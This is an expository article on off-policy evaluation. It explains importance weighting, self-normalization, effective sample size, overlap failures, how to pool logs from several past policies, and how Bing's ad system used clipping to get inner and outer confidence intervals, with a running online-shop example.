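# Off-policy evaluation with outcomes logged by outdated policies

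## What old outcome logs can say about a current policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using records from a different rule. Such a rule is called a policy, and it gives each possible action a probability in each situation. One version of a recommender system, an advertising server or a treatment protocol usually counts as one policy. Off-policy evaluation is useful when a live trial of the new policy would be slow, expensive or dangerous.

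Off-policy evaluation matters most for systems that change often. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017) observe in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* that most online systems update their policies frequently, so logs pile up from versions no longer in use. The usual alternative is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a share of users and measures the outcomes. A poor version harms the users who get it, and traffic limits how many versions a team can try. When outcomes are slow to arrive, the team may have replaced the tested version before the results are in.

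Suppose an online shop emails each customer one of two offers, A or B, and records whether the customer orders again within 60 days. The shop updates the policy that picks the offer every two weeks, so version 5 is already in use when the first version 1 customers reach day 60. The policy lag, the number of updates between the version that produced a record and the version under study, is four. The shop's first complete outcomes come from version 1, and it has none yet for version 5, the version it has to decide about.

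### The record and the weight

A usable record has four parts: the situation x (what the system knew about the customer), the action a (the offer sent), the outcome r, and the propensity p (the probability that the policy in use at the time would choose that action). Version 1 is the logging policy, π₀, also called the behaviour policy in reinforcement learning. Version 5 is the target policy, π. The shop wants to know its value V, the average outcome if π had picked all the offers.

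The plain average of the old outcomes estimates the value of version 1. It is wrong for version 5 because the two versions send the offers in different proportions, and the log cannot fill the gap directly, since it shows what a customer did after offer A and never what the same customer would have done after B. The remedy is to count each record more or less heavily according to how much more or less often the target policy would have taken the recorded action. This factor is the importance weight:

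w = π(a | x) / p

The inverse propensity estimator is the average of the weighted outcomes over the n records:

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

If version 5 sends B nine times as often as version 1 did, every old B record counts nine times.

The estimator is unbiased, and the proof is short. Write m(x, a) for the mean outcome of action a in situation x, and P(x) for the frequency of the situation. The expected value of one weighted record under the logging policy is

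Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × m(x, a) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) × m(x, a) = V

The old probability cancels, leaving the new one. This argument doesn't depend on how outcomes vary with situations and actions. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) contrasts this strength with the estimator's large variance when the two policies differ substantially. The formula also doesn't include versions 2, 3 and 4, so four updates that barely changed the probabilities do little harm, while a single update that introduced a new action can make the log unusable.

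The cancellation requires the denominator, π₀(a | x), to be positive for every action and situation in which π(a | x) is positive. This is the overlap condition, which Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call full support in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. Agarwal's group uses a slightly weaker condition, which allows an action to be missing from the log if its outcome is zero.

The propensity also has to be correct. An operator can usually compute it exactly, because the operator wrote the old policy and can keep its code. If an analyst has to guess it afterwards, an error in the guess distorts the estimate. For example, entering a true propensity of 0.1 as 0.05 doubles the contribution of every record with that propensity.

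### Variance and self-normalization

Being right on average is little comfort if single estimates scatter widely. For independent records the variance of the inverse propensity estimator is

(1/n) × (E₀[w²r²] − V²)

where E₀ is the average under the logging policy. The weight enters squared, so a few records with large weights can dominate everything else. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, split the variance into three parts for a target policy that always picks one action per situation. One part comes from the randomness of outcomes and another from the mix of situations. The remaining part is a penalty for the weighting itself, and it contains the factor (1 − p)/p, where p is the old policy's probability of the action the new policy would pick. That factor is 1 when p is one half, 9 when p is 0.1 and 99 when p is 0.01. Many practitioners therefore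 cap the weights at a limit, called clipping, and accept some bias in return.

Part of this scatter comes from chance variation in how often each offer was sent, not from outcomes. Suppose version 1 sends offer B with probability 0.1 and version 5 sends it with probability 0.9, regardless of the customer, and both send offer A otherwise. If 60% of customers return after B and 50% after A, the true value of version 5 is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. A log of 1,000 records from version 1 should contain about 100 with offer B. Suppose it happens to contain 110, of which 66 returned, and 890 with offer A, of which 445 returned. Both return rates match the true ones, but the estimate is about 0.64 because the ten extra B records each get a weight of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

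Self-normalization removes most of this error by dividing by the sum of the weights in place of the number of records:

estimate = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

On the same log, the self-normalized estimator gives 0.591. Its result is a weighted average of observed outcomes, so it always stays within their range, whereas the plain estimator can produce a return rate above 100%. The self-normalized estimator is biased in small samples because the ratio of two unbiased quantities is not itself unbiased. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) prove in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that, given overlap, the estimate still converges to the true value as the log grows.

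Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study a newer alternative to self-normalization that subtracts a constant β from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards. They prove that, in large samples, self-normalization behaves like this estimator with β set to V. They also prove that the variance is lowest when β is the covariance of w and wr divided by the variance of w, so the estimator with this β never does worse than self-normalization in large samples. They expect the gain to matter most when the policies are far apart. The shop's policies are far apart, but the gain is negligible because offer B accounts for nearly all of both the large weights and the value. The best β is 0.601, against a V of 0.59, and using it reduces the variance by less than 0.1%. For very small logs, Jeunen and Gupta regard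 self-normalization as the stable default.

### How many records are left

A convenient way to express the loss of precision is the effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define it as the number of fresh records, drawn from the target policy itself, that would give an estimate as precise as the self-normalized one. Computing it exactly requires the variances that the analyst does not know, so nearly everyone uses an approximation:

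effective sample size ≈ n / (1 + Var(w)), computed from a log as (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Under overlap the weights average 1, so 1 + Var(w) is the mean squared weight. The shop's old version sends B with probability 0.1 and the new version with probability 0.9, so a B record has weight 9 and an A record has weight 0.11. The mean squared weight is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 0.0123 = 8.11, which gives 1,000 records an effective sample size of about 123. The table varies only the old version's probability of sending B, and its standard errors assume the return rates above.

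| Old probability of B | Weight of a B record | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Standard error, plain | Standard error, self-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.64 | 610 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 8.11 | 123 | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 81.01 | 12 | 0.220 | 0.139 |
| 0 | no B records | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

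If the old policy chose B with probability 0.1, the shop can still tell a good version from a terrible one. If that probability was 0.01, the log holds about ten B records, and the standard error is 14 percentage points on a return rate of 59%, which is too large for most decisions. The shop would then need roughly 81,000 old records to match the precision of 1,000 fresh ones.

These figures are a rule of thumb. Elvira and colleagues show that the formula is the result of two rounds of simplification, after which it no longer depends on the outcome, so it can be far off. With return rates of 60% and 50%, it is nearly exact. It gives 123 fresh records at 0.1, and the self-normalized estimate is as precise as 124. The plain estimate is only as precise as 54. But if every B customer returned and no A customer did, the self-normalized estimate would be as precise as 1,000 fresh records, and the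 formula would still give 123.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) reproduces a variant by the statistician Art Owen that multiplies each weight by the size of the outcome first. For the shop, it gives about 72. Customers who did not return drop out of the calculation, so the figure to compare this with is 590, the value for fresh records.

A more dangerous fault is that the formula depends only on the weights that happen to be in the log, and it always gives a value between 1 and n. If the old version sends B once in a thousand times, the mean squared weight is 810 and the 1,000 records are worth about one. But 37% of such logs contain no B records. The remaining records all have the same weight, so the formula gives 1,000, its maximum.

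A second check, the average weight, catches this. Under overlap its expected value is 1, as Swaminathan and Joachims point out, and a large departure from 1 is a sign of a bad estimate. In the log without B records, the average weight is 0.1. An analyst should look at both numbers and, ideally, the old policy's actual probabilities.

### When the old policy never took the action

If version 1 never sent B, the log contains no information about B, and more logging by version 1 won't help. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the bias of the plain estimator then equals minus the target policy's expected outcome on the missing actions. Here that is −0.9 × 0.6 = −0.54, so the estimate averages 0.05 when the truth is 0.59. The self-normalized estimate is much closer to the truth at 0.50, but it is the value of sending A to everybody. *DOLCE* (2025) identifies the same problem with common remedies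 for weak overlap, such as trimming the problematic records. These remedies stabilise the estimate but usually change the population it describes, so they don't help someone who wants to know about the missing part.

Without a further assumption, the shop can report only an interval for the value of version 5. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, divide a policy's value into the part that the log identifies and the part that it does not, and bound the latter. Return rates lie between 0 and 1, so the value of version 5 is at least 0.05 (if no B customer returns) and at most 0.95 (if all of them do). Bounds of this type, which go back to the economist Charles Manski, are nearly useless here because they are so far apart.

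The bounds tighten if the old version sent B to some customers and the analyst assumes that B's return rate changes gradually from one kind of customer to the next. Say version 1 sent B only to people with up to five past orders, and those with five returned 60% of the time. If each additional order can shift the rate by at most two percentage points, the rate at eight orders is between 54% and 66%. In Khan and colleagues' approach, the analyst raises the assumed limit to see how soon the conclusion stops holding. A fitted outcome model would give a single figure for the same customers, but the analyst would have to trust its extrapolation. If version 1 sent B to nobody, the assumption of gradual change doesn't help, because there is no observed return rate to extend from.

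The problem is easier to address before the data are collected. Agarwal's group recommends setting a minimum probability for every action when a policy goes live. With a 5% minimum for B, the shop's 1,000 records would have an effective sample size of about 62, but 50 customers would get an offer that version 1 rated worse.

A team that knows something about its next version can do better than exploring all actions evenly. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the target policy spreads its choices over the ten actions with the best reward probabilities, and a logging policy that favours high-reward actions yields much tighter estimates. This requires a good guess about the target policy. If later versions could choose any action, the logging policy guarantees overlap only by giving every action a positive probability. Khan and colleagues note that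 in high-stakes settings, trying undesirable actions can be ethically or financially unacceptable.

### Three ways a record ages

The weight corrects for the change in policy, but not for the two other ways in which the shop's old records differ from fresh ones.

Version 5 sends the offers in different proportions than version 1. Importance weights fully correct for this difference on average if there is overlap and the propensities are correct, but they introduce the variance just described.

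When outcomes are delayed, some customers who will return have not yet done so thirty days after the emails went out. If half of the eventual returners have ordered by then and the shop enters zero for everyone else, the weighted estimate of version 5 is 0.295 instead of 0.59. Weighting does not correct this, because a premature zero adds nothing to the estimate even with a weight of nine. Leaving out the customers who have not yet ordered is worse, because only successes remain and the self-normalized estimate is 100%.

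If the shop waits until day 60, the outcomes will be complete, but the shop will have kept updating its policy in the meantime. The logs will then come from an older version of the policy than the current one. Importance weighting can correct for this policy lag, but the effective number of records falls as the two versions diverge.

The remaining possibility is that the same action now leads to a different outcome. If a competitor copies offer B and the offer's return rate falls from 60% to 40%, version 5 is now worth 0.41. The old records, even perfectly weighted, still give 0.59, and having ten times as many would only narrow the error bars around the wrong number. The proof of unbiasedness no longer applies because it uses the same m(x, a) for the old and new periods. Agarwal's group states this assumption explicitly, with a fixed distribution of situations and fixed feedback for each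 situation and action. Detecting a change in m requires newer outcomes or outside knowledge of what changed, because the ratios of action probabilities don't reveal it.

A shift in the mix of situations is a related but milder problem. If the shop's customers are younger than they were under version 1, the ratio of action probabilities does not correct for the change. A separate weight can correct for it if the log records age and customers of a given age still respond as they did. For each age, this weight is the share of customers who are that age now divided by the share who were that age under version 1.

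### Evaluating a policy and training one

So far the target policy has been fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes. Many systems also use weighted old records to train the next policy, by searching many candidates for the one with the highest estimate. Dudík and colleagues treat evaluation and optimization as separate tasks and expect better evaluation to generally improve optimization. But the search favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high, so an estimator that is unbiased for each policy separately is biased upward for the policy the search selects.

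Importance weighting can greatly overestimate the value of a policy that was fitted to the same log used to evaluate it. Swaminathan and Joachims construct a case with k situations and k actions in which (restated with rewards in place of losses) the one right action earns 2 and every other action earns 1. The logging policy picks at random, so each propensity is 1/k. A candidate policy that repeats whatever action the log shows for each situation has weights that all equal k. If no situation occurs twice in the log, the candidate's estimated value is at least k, so at least 100 when k is 100, although no policy can earn more than 2.

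Subtracting 2 from every reward reverses the problem. All rewards are now zero or negative, so a candidate that avoids every logged action gets the best possible estimate, exactly zero. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting, because the search improves the estimate through the weights without finding which actions earn higher rewards. In the original case, self-normalization prevents the absurd values by giving the candidate that copies the log the average logged reward, about 1.01.

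Missing overlap does more harm in training than in evaluation. An action that is absent from the log adds zero to the plain estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, where zero is a perfect score. A good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad one puts 0.6 of its probability on actions that never appear in the log. If those actions account for −0.6 of its value, its estimate rises to −0.1, the same as the good policy's, and training may return either one even with unlimited data. Clipping does not help because it reduces variance, and this error is bias.

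The log also becomes less useful for evaluating a policy as training changes that policy. If the policy starts out identical to version 1, which sends B with probability 0.1, the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 1,000. This falls to 360 once training has raised the probability of B to 0.5, and to 123 at 0.9. When an outcome follows a sequence of decisions, the effective sample size falls much faster because the weights multiply along the sequence.

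For single decisions, Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to handle actions missing from the log: forbidding them, filling in predicted rewards for them, and limiting how much probability a candidate policy may place on them. They found the limit particularly effective. It is also convenient in practice, because the finished system does not have to check every earlier logging policy before it acts.

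## Combining logs from several past versions of a system

If the shop keeps updating its system, it will soon have complete outcomes from several old versions, some close to the current one and some far from it. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2017 that the obvious approach, pooling the records and weighting each one by its own propensity, can be worse than discarding half of the data.

### Two old policies and one new one

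Their example has two equally common situations and two actions. Two old policies each logged one record. The last three columns give each policy's probability of taking the action in that situation.

| Situation | Action | Outcome | Old policy 1 | Old policy 2 | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | a₁ | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| x₁ | a₂ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | a₁ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
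| x₂ | a₂ | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In both situations one action is worth 10 and the other is worth 1. The target policy picks the better action with probability 0.8, so its value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. Old policy 2 behaves much like the target, while old policy 1 usually picks the worse action.

The naive estimator applies inverse propensity weighting to the pooled log. A record from policy 1 contributes (0.8 / 0.2) × 10 = 40 if it shows the better action, which happens one time in five, and (0.2 / 0.8) × 1 = 0.25 otherwise. These contributions average 8.2, the correct value, but their variance is 252.81. A record from policy 2 contributes 8.89 for the better action and 2 for the other, with a variance of 4.27. The naive estimate averages the contributions of the two records, so its variance is (252.81 + 4.27) / 4 = 64.27. Deleting the record from policy 1 leaves the estimate unbiased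 and reduces its variance to 4.27, about one-fifteenth as much.

Let v be the variance of one weighted outcome from policy 1 divided by the same variance for policy 2, and let r be the size of log 1 divided by the size of log 2. The variance formula implies that deleting log 1 improves the naive estimate exactly when v is greater than r + 2. In the example, v is about 59, so deleting log 1 helps as long as it is less than about 57 times as large as log 2.

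Agarwal's group calls the variance of one weighted outcome the divergence of the logging policy from the target. The name is slightly misleading, because a policy's divergence from itself isn't zero. Here, a new record from the target policy would have a variance of 12.96, three times that of a record from policy 2, because policy 2 more often takes the action that produces most of the target's value. An old log can be more informative than a new one of the same size, although nobody could tell without already knowing which action is valuable.

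### Balancing and discounting

The balanced estimator replaces each record's own propensity with the average probability of the action over all the logging policies, each counted in proportion to the size of its log:

balanced estimate = (1/n) Σ r × π(a | x) / π_avg(a | x), where π_avg = Σₖ (nₖ/n) πₖ

In the example, the better action has an average probability of (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55. Its weight is 0.8 / 0.55 = 1.45 in both logs, which removes the weight of 4 that caused the high variance. The variance falls from 64.27 to 12.43. Agarwal and colleagues prove that balancing never has a higher variance than the naive estimator when every logging policy has overlap with the target. But the analyst would still do better to delete the first record, which gives a variance of 4.27.

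Balancing has a second advantage, which matters more for a system that changes often. The naive estimator requires each logging policy to have overlap with the target, while the balanced one requires only that the policies have it jointly. This is enough because the expected number of records of an action, summed over all logs, is proportional to n × π_avg, which cancels the denominator even if one policy never took the action. Suppose one version of the shop's policy sent only offer A, the next sent only offer B, and each left 500 records. With the earlier return rates of 50% for A and 60% for B, the naive estimate of version 5 averages 0.295, half the true value. The balanced estimator uses an average probability of 0.5 for each offer, and its estimate averages the correct 0.59.

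In the combined log, every B record comes from a different period than every A record, so if customers ordered more in the second period for some other reason, the estimate will include that increase in the effect of offer B. The assumption that customers and their responses stay the same therefore matters more here than for a log in which one version sent both offers.

The weighted estimator keeps each record's own propensity and discounts whole logs. Each record from log k gets an extra factor λₖ, proportional to one over that log's divergence σₖ²:

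λₖ = (1/σₖ²) / Σⱼ (nⱼ/σⱼ²)

In the example, the factors are about 0.02 for policy 1 and 0.98 for policy 2, giving a variance of 1 / (1/252.81 + 1/4.27) = 4.20, which Agarwal's group reports as 4.19. This is the lowest variance that any fixed discounting of whole logs can achieve, and it is only slightly below the 4.27 obtained by deleting policy 1's log. Even this small improvement can't be achieved in practice, because computing the divergences exactly requires knowing the outcome of every action in every situation, which would make an estimator unnecessary.

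The weights therefore have to be estimated from the data. Agarwal and colleagues estimate each divergence by the sample variance of the weighted outcomes within one log. This estimate can be badly wrong in small logs. About 11% of the time, ten records from policy 1 contain no instance of the better action. All ten weighted outcomes are then 0.25 and their sample variance is zero, so the formula gives that log all the weight and the final estimate is 0.25 instead of 8.2. The effective sample size formula fails in the same way when the rare records with large importance weights are missing.

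### What happened on real classification data

To test whether the example was unusual, Agarwal's group turned three public classification datasets (Scene, Yeast and LYRL) into logs. Each item can have several labels at once, from a set of 6 in Scene, 14 in Yeast and 4 in LYRL. The action is the set of labels that a policy assigns, and the outcome is the number of labels it gets right. The policies were conditional random fields, which are classifiers that give every possible set of labels an explicit probability.

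The researchers trained the target policy on 35% of the training data and old policy 2 on 30%, which made the two similar. They trained old policy 1 on between 2% and 20%, so its distance from the target varied widely. They also varied the size of log 1 from a tenth to nine times the size of log 2. They knew the true labels and all the probabilities, so they could calculate the variances exactly.

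As the v > r + 2 rule predicts, deleting log 1 lowered the naive estimator's variance when policy 1 was very different and its log was small, but became harmful as the policies grew more alike or log 1 grew larger. Balancing and discounting both improved most on the naive estimator when the old policies differed strongly. Discounting did better than balancing when the old policies were far apart and worse when they were close, and the group found no theoretical reason to prefer either in general. With two logs of equal size, a few hundred records were enough for the estimated weights to perform about as well as the exact ones.

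These results are reliable for the cases they cover, because the variances are exact and so have no sampling error. But those cases involve only two logs at a time and classifiers trained on correct labels, whereas a deployed system trains each version on the outcomes that earlier versions happened to collect.

### The lowest variance that several logs allow

Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, present an estimator that is at least as good as both of the previous two in large samples, so an analyst does not need a rule for choosing between them. This doubly robust estimator takes an outcome model's predictions and adds an importance-weighted correction for the model's errors. The correction uses the balanced weight, which has π_avg in the denominator. If the outcome model predicts zero everywhere, the estimator reduces to the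 balanced estimator.

They prove that no estimator in a very broad class can have a large-sample variance below V*/n, where

V* = E[(π / π_avg)² × σ²(x, a)] + Var[v(x)]

The expectation is over the pooled log, σ²(x, a) is the variance of the outcome when the situation and action are fixed, and v(x) is the target policy's expected outcome in situation x. The first term is outcome noise, amplified by the weights. The second is random variation in which situations were logged. The doubly robust estimator reaches this bound if its outcome model converges to the truth. The bound is the same whether or not the analyst knows the logging policies or which policy produced each record. Kallus and colleagues fit the outcome model on one part of the records and apply it to another, then swap the parts, so that the noise in a record's outcome doesn't affect the model's prediction for that record.

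In Agarwal's example the bound is zero. Each action always gives the same outcome and both situations are worth 8.2, so a correct outcome model leaves nothing to chance. A more realistic version adds random noise with a variance of 1 to every outcome:

| Estimator | Records used | Variance, original example | Variance with noisy outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | both | 64.27 | 65.36 |
| Naive | policy 2 only | 4.27 | 5.38 |
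| Balanced | both | 12.43 | 13.05 |
| Weighted, exact divergences | both | 4.20 | 5.27 |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | policy 2 only | 0 | 1.11 |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | both | 0 | 0.63 |

The last two rows show that with a correct outcome model, keeping the record from policy 1 cuts the variance from 1.11 to 0.63. Keeping more logs helps in general when the outcome model is correct, because the noise term has the expected number of records of each action in its denominator, and another log can only raise that number. Deleting the record helped the naive and balanced estimators because they have to average out the difference between outcomes of 10 and 1, which the outcome model already explains.

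A wrong outcome model reduces this gain. The estimate stays unbiased if the logging policies are known, but its variance rises above the bound. Kallus and colleagues therefore also propose choosing the outcome model that minimises the estimate's variance, instead of the one that predicts outcomes best. They tested their estimators on two datasets of handwritten digits, using logs from two old policies. One followed a trained classifier 95% of the time and the other followed it 5% of the time, and both guessed at random otherwise. They had to estimate the logging probabilities. Over 200 repetitions at each of seven ratios of log sizes, no older method was consistently best, and the new estimators had lower errors. The variance-minimising model generally did better than the ordinary one, especially when most records came from the mostly random policy. On one dataset, the ordinary model did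 better when most records came from the more accurate policy, possibly because the variance is hard to minimise numerically.

Their variance-minimising method also uses the fact that the log sizes are fixed. On the digits, this cut the error by up to 45% compared with a version that treated the pooled log as one random sample. Fixed sizes also reduce the variance of plain balancing. In Agarwal's example, the balanced estimator's variance is 12.43 with one record from each policy, but it would be 24.61 if a coin toss had decided which policy produced each of the two records. Under balancing, a record from policy 1 averages 3.26 and a record from policy 2 averages 13.14. One average is too low and the other too high, and the two errors cancel exactly only if each policy supplies its planned share of the records.

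### When each version learned from the one before

The discussion so far assumes that the old policies were fixed in advance. In practice, the outcomes of version 1 help determine version 2, whose outcomes help determine version 3, so chance variation in an early log affects what the later logs contain. Kallus and colleagues left this case for future work.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with two equally good actions. In the first half, each action has probability 0.5. In the second half, the action with the better average so far has probability 0.9 and the other has 0.1. An action's plain average outcome then underestimates its true mean, on average. An action that was lucky early gets many more trials, which bring its average back toward the true mean, but an unlucky action gets few, so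 its average tends to stay too low.

Weighting by the propensity in force at the time removes the bias. Given the earlier outcomes, that propensity is a known number, so each weighted record still has the right mean. But the usual confidence interval fails, because the estimates don't follow a normal distribution even in a large trial. In the second half, an action has probability 0.9 if it won the first half and 0.1 if it lost, so its weighted records contribute nine times as much variance if it lost. The estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one.

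The balanced estimator's confidence interval is no longer valid, and its estimate is also biased downward. The bias arises because its denominator includes probabilities that were set later, in response to the outcomes it is weighting. An action that did better in the first half has an average probability of 0.7 over the whole trial, and one that did worse has 0.3. First-half outcomes therefore get more than twice as much weight when an action did worse by chance as when it did better by chance. In this trial, the bias is about 18% of the standard error, and that share stays the same however long the trial runs.

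Slow outcomes postpone this problem. The shop's first complete outcomes arrive during version 5, so they cannot influence any version before version 6. The logs of the first five versions are therefore independent in this respect, unless the shop also trained on early orders.

Hadad and colleagues restore valid intervals by averaging the doubly robust terms with unequal weights. The simplest scheme weights each record in proportion to the square root of the action's probability when the record was logged, so every record contributes about the same variance however the experiment unfolds. The weights introduce a small bias that disappears in large samples. In simulations with 100,000 trials of three actions, the intervals had close to their nominal coverage even for a bad action with only about 50 records. The unweighted average often had a smaller error when the actions differed clearly,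 but its standard confidence intervals were unreliable. The method fails for an action that the system permanently abandons after a few trials.

Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, extend the idea to policies that respond to the situation. Here every record may come from a new policy, so there is no log from which to estimate a divergence. They use a stand-in that needs no outcomes:

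Σₐ π(a | x)² / pₜ(a | x)

where pₜ is the logging policy at the time of record t. This is the mean squared importance weight, the quantity behind the effective sample size. One of their schemes weights each record by one over this number. For the shop's version 5, a record from a version that sent B with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 1/8.11 = 0.12, a record from a version at 0.5 gets 0.61, and a record from a version at 0.9 gets 1. A more cautious scheme takes the square roots, 0.35, 0.78 and 1. It reduces the variance less, but it is the one for which they prove that confidence intervals become valid in large samples. The proof requires the probabilities to shrink slowly and the system's long-run behaviour not to depend on early luck.

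Overlap can improve in one situation while it gets worse in another, so Zhan and colleagues also let the weights differ by situation. They tested the methods on 86 classification datasets, with records from a system that chose each action with roughly its estimated probability of being the best. Adaptive weighting beat the equally weighted doubly robust estimator on most datasets and halved the error on many. Weights that differed by situation did better still, but the resulting confidence intervals fell short of their intended coverage in a simulation where all actions were equally good.

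Newer work uses the pooled denominator again, under restrictions. In *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, Biswas and Zhu (2026) consider a team that can pay for more records from existing policies, each with its own price. Their algorithm repeatedly buys from the policy that most reduces the estimated variance per unit of cost. When there are several target policies, it focuses on the one with the largest variance. Although the final mix of logs depends on the outcomes observed during collection, they prove that the pooled doubly robust estimate becomes normal in large samples and reaches the bound of Kallus and colleagues.

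Biswas and Zhu's proof works because the mix of logging policies settles on the same optimal shares regardless of early random variation. In Hadad's two-action trial, the average probability of choosing an action instead ends at 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the results of the first half. Biswas and Zhu also assume fixed logging policies, with only the choice among them adapting, so their theorem doesn't cover a chain of retrained versions. For such a chain, it is safer to use each record's own propensity and adaptive weights.

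*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) studies estimators of this kind, with and without an outcome model, but its target is the average over the people in the experiment. That average is more useful for reporting on a finished trial than for making a decision about version 5, which will serve new customers.

Dependence between the logs is less of an obstacle for training. In *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, Haddouche and Sakhi (2025) repeatedly retrain a policy on all earlier logs, deploy it and add its records to the logs. They keep each record's own propensity but shrink large weights. For example, a reward of 1 for an action with probability 0.01 under the old policy and 0.9 under the new one would normally count as 90, but it counts as about 22 when their smoothing constant is 0.1. They prove a bound on the policy's true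 performance that holds after every update, even though each version is trained on the outcomes of its predecessors.

Their experiments fixed the total number of records and varied only the number of updates. On CIFAR100, an image dataset with 100 possible actions, the better of their two methods earned an average reward of 0.21 when all records came from a policy that guessed at random. It earned 0.46 with ten rounds of collection and retraining, and 0.56 with a hundred, where a perfect policy would earn 0.8. On MNIST, a dataset of digits with ten possible actions, the reward rose from 0.68 to 0.79 after ten rounds and then stopped improving. Each update made the logging policy choose good actions more often, so later records overlapped better with the policies worth considering. Their methods also beat an earlier one that trains only on the latest batch, but that method also uses different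 batch sizes and a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the old logs.

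## Search advertising at Bing: how much an old log leaves unknown

A reader can't tell from a weighted estimate alone whether it depends on thousands of relevant records from the old log or on five. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) addressed this problem in the advertising system of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It gave each estimate two intervals, one for the uncertainty from having too few records and one for the uncertainty about actions that the old policy rarely or never took.

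### A randomized reserve price

When someone searches on Bing, advertisers compete in an auction for places on the results page. The system scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated probability of a click. Users are most likely to notice ads in the part of the page called the mainline, and an ad appears there only if its score reaches a minimum called the reserve. A higher reserve moves some ads from the mainline to the sidebar. Bottou's team wanted to know how a different reserve would change the number of mainline ads, the clicks and the revenue per page. Live tests of such changes typically took a couple of months.

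To create a usable log, the engine multiplied all the mainline reserves on each page by a random number. These multipliers averaged 1, and 95% of them were between 0.52 and 1.74. They followed a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms formed a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The log covered 22 million pages over five weeks.

The multiplier is the action here, and a policy is a distribution of multipliers. To estimate the effect of an 18% cut in the reserves, the analyst shifts the distribution down by 18% and weights each page by its multiplier's new density divided by its old density. A page with a multiplier of 0.6 then gets a weight of 2.2, and a page with a multiplier of 1.5 gets a weight of 0.3.

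The team checked this estimate against a second, equally large group of pages on which the engine actually used reserves about 18% lower. The measured numbers of ads and clicks and the revenue closely matched the estimates. Compared with pages from the unmodified system, the randomization slightly raised the number of mainline ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

This was a fairly easy test. With an 18% cut, the mean squared weight is only 1.55, so the log has an effective sample size of about 14 million pages. Both groups of pages came from the same weeks, so comparing them could not reveal errors caused by an ageing log. Bottou and colleagues explicitly excluded from their question the reactions of users and advertisers, who might behave differently after months of lower reserves.

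### Clipping and the direction of its bias

Larger changes produce larger weights, which clipping limits. The usual version lowers every weight above some value R to R, but Bottou and colleagues mainly use a version that sets every weight of R or more to zero. They got consistent results with R equal to the fifth-largest weight in the log, although they note that the theory requires choosing R before looking at the data.

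Suppose all outcomes are between 0 and M. After clipping, no weighted outcome can exceed R × M, so its square is at most R × M times the weighted outcome. The average weighted outcome is at most V, the target policy's value, so the variance of an estimate from n records is at most R × M × V / n. Without clipping, the variance has no such general limit.

Clipping introduces bias. A clipped weight is never larger than the original, so the estimate is too low on average when outcomes are non-negative, and too high on average when they are zero or less, such as losses recorded as negative numbers.

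The weights also show how large this bias can be. Under overlap the original weights average 1. If the clipped weights average W, clipping has removed a share 1 − W of the target policy's probability. The outcomes that belong to this share are worth at least 0 and at most M each, so

clipped value ≤ V ≤ clipped value + M × (1 − W)

In the online shop, version 1 sends offer B with probability 0.1 and version 5 sends it with probability 0.9, so B records have a weight of 9. With a limit of 5, setting large weights to zero removes every B record. The clipped value is 0.05 and W is 0.1, so the true value is between 0.05 and 0.95. Lowering the weights to 5 instead gives a clipped value of 0.35 and a W of 0.6, so the range narrows to 0.35 to 0.75. The true value is 0.59. For the same R, lowering the weights always gives bounds at least as narrow as setting them to zero.

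The inequality holds even without overlap, because an action that the old policy never took adds nothing to W and so counts as missing probability. Self-normalization would hide this missing probability. With the B weights set to zero, the self-normalized estimate is the return rate for offer A alone, as it is for a log without B records.

### The outer and the inner interval

Bottou and colleagues use an outer confidence interval to represent the sampling error of the clipped value. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. The inner confidence interval starts at the clipped value and extends M × (1 − W) above it, plus a small allowance because W is an estimate. It reflects uncertainty about actions the old policy rarely tried. The names come from the team's plots, which show the inner interval as a filled band inside the outer curves.

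With weights capped at 5, the shop's outer interval extends about 7 percentage points either side of the clipped value for 1,000 records, and less than one point either side for 100,000. The inner interval is 40 points wide in both cases.

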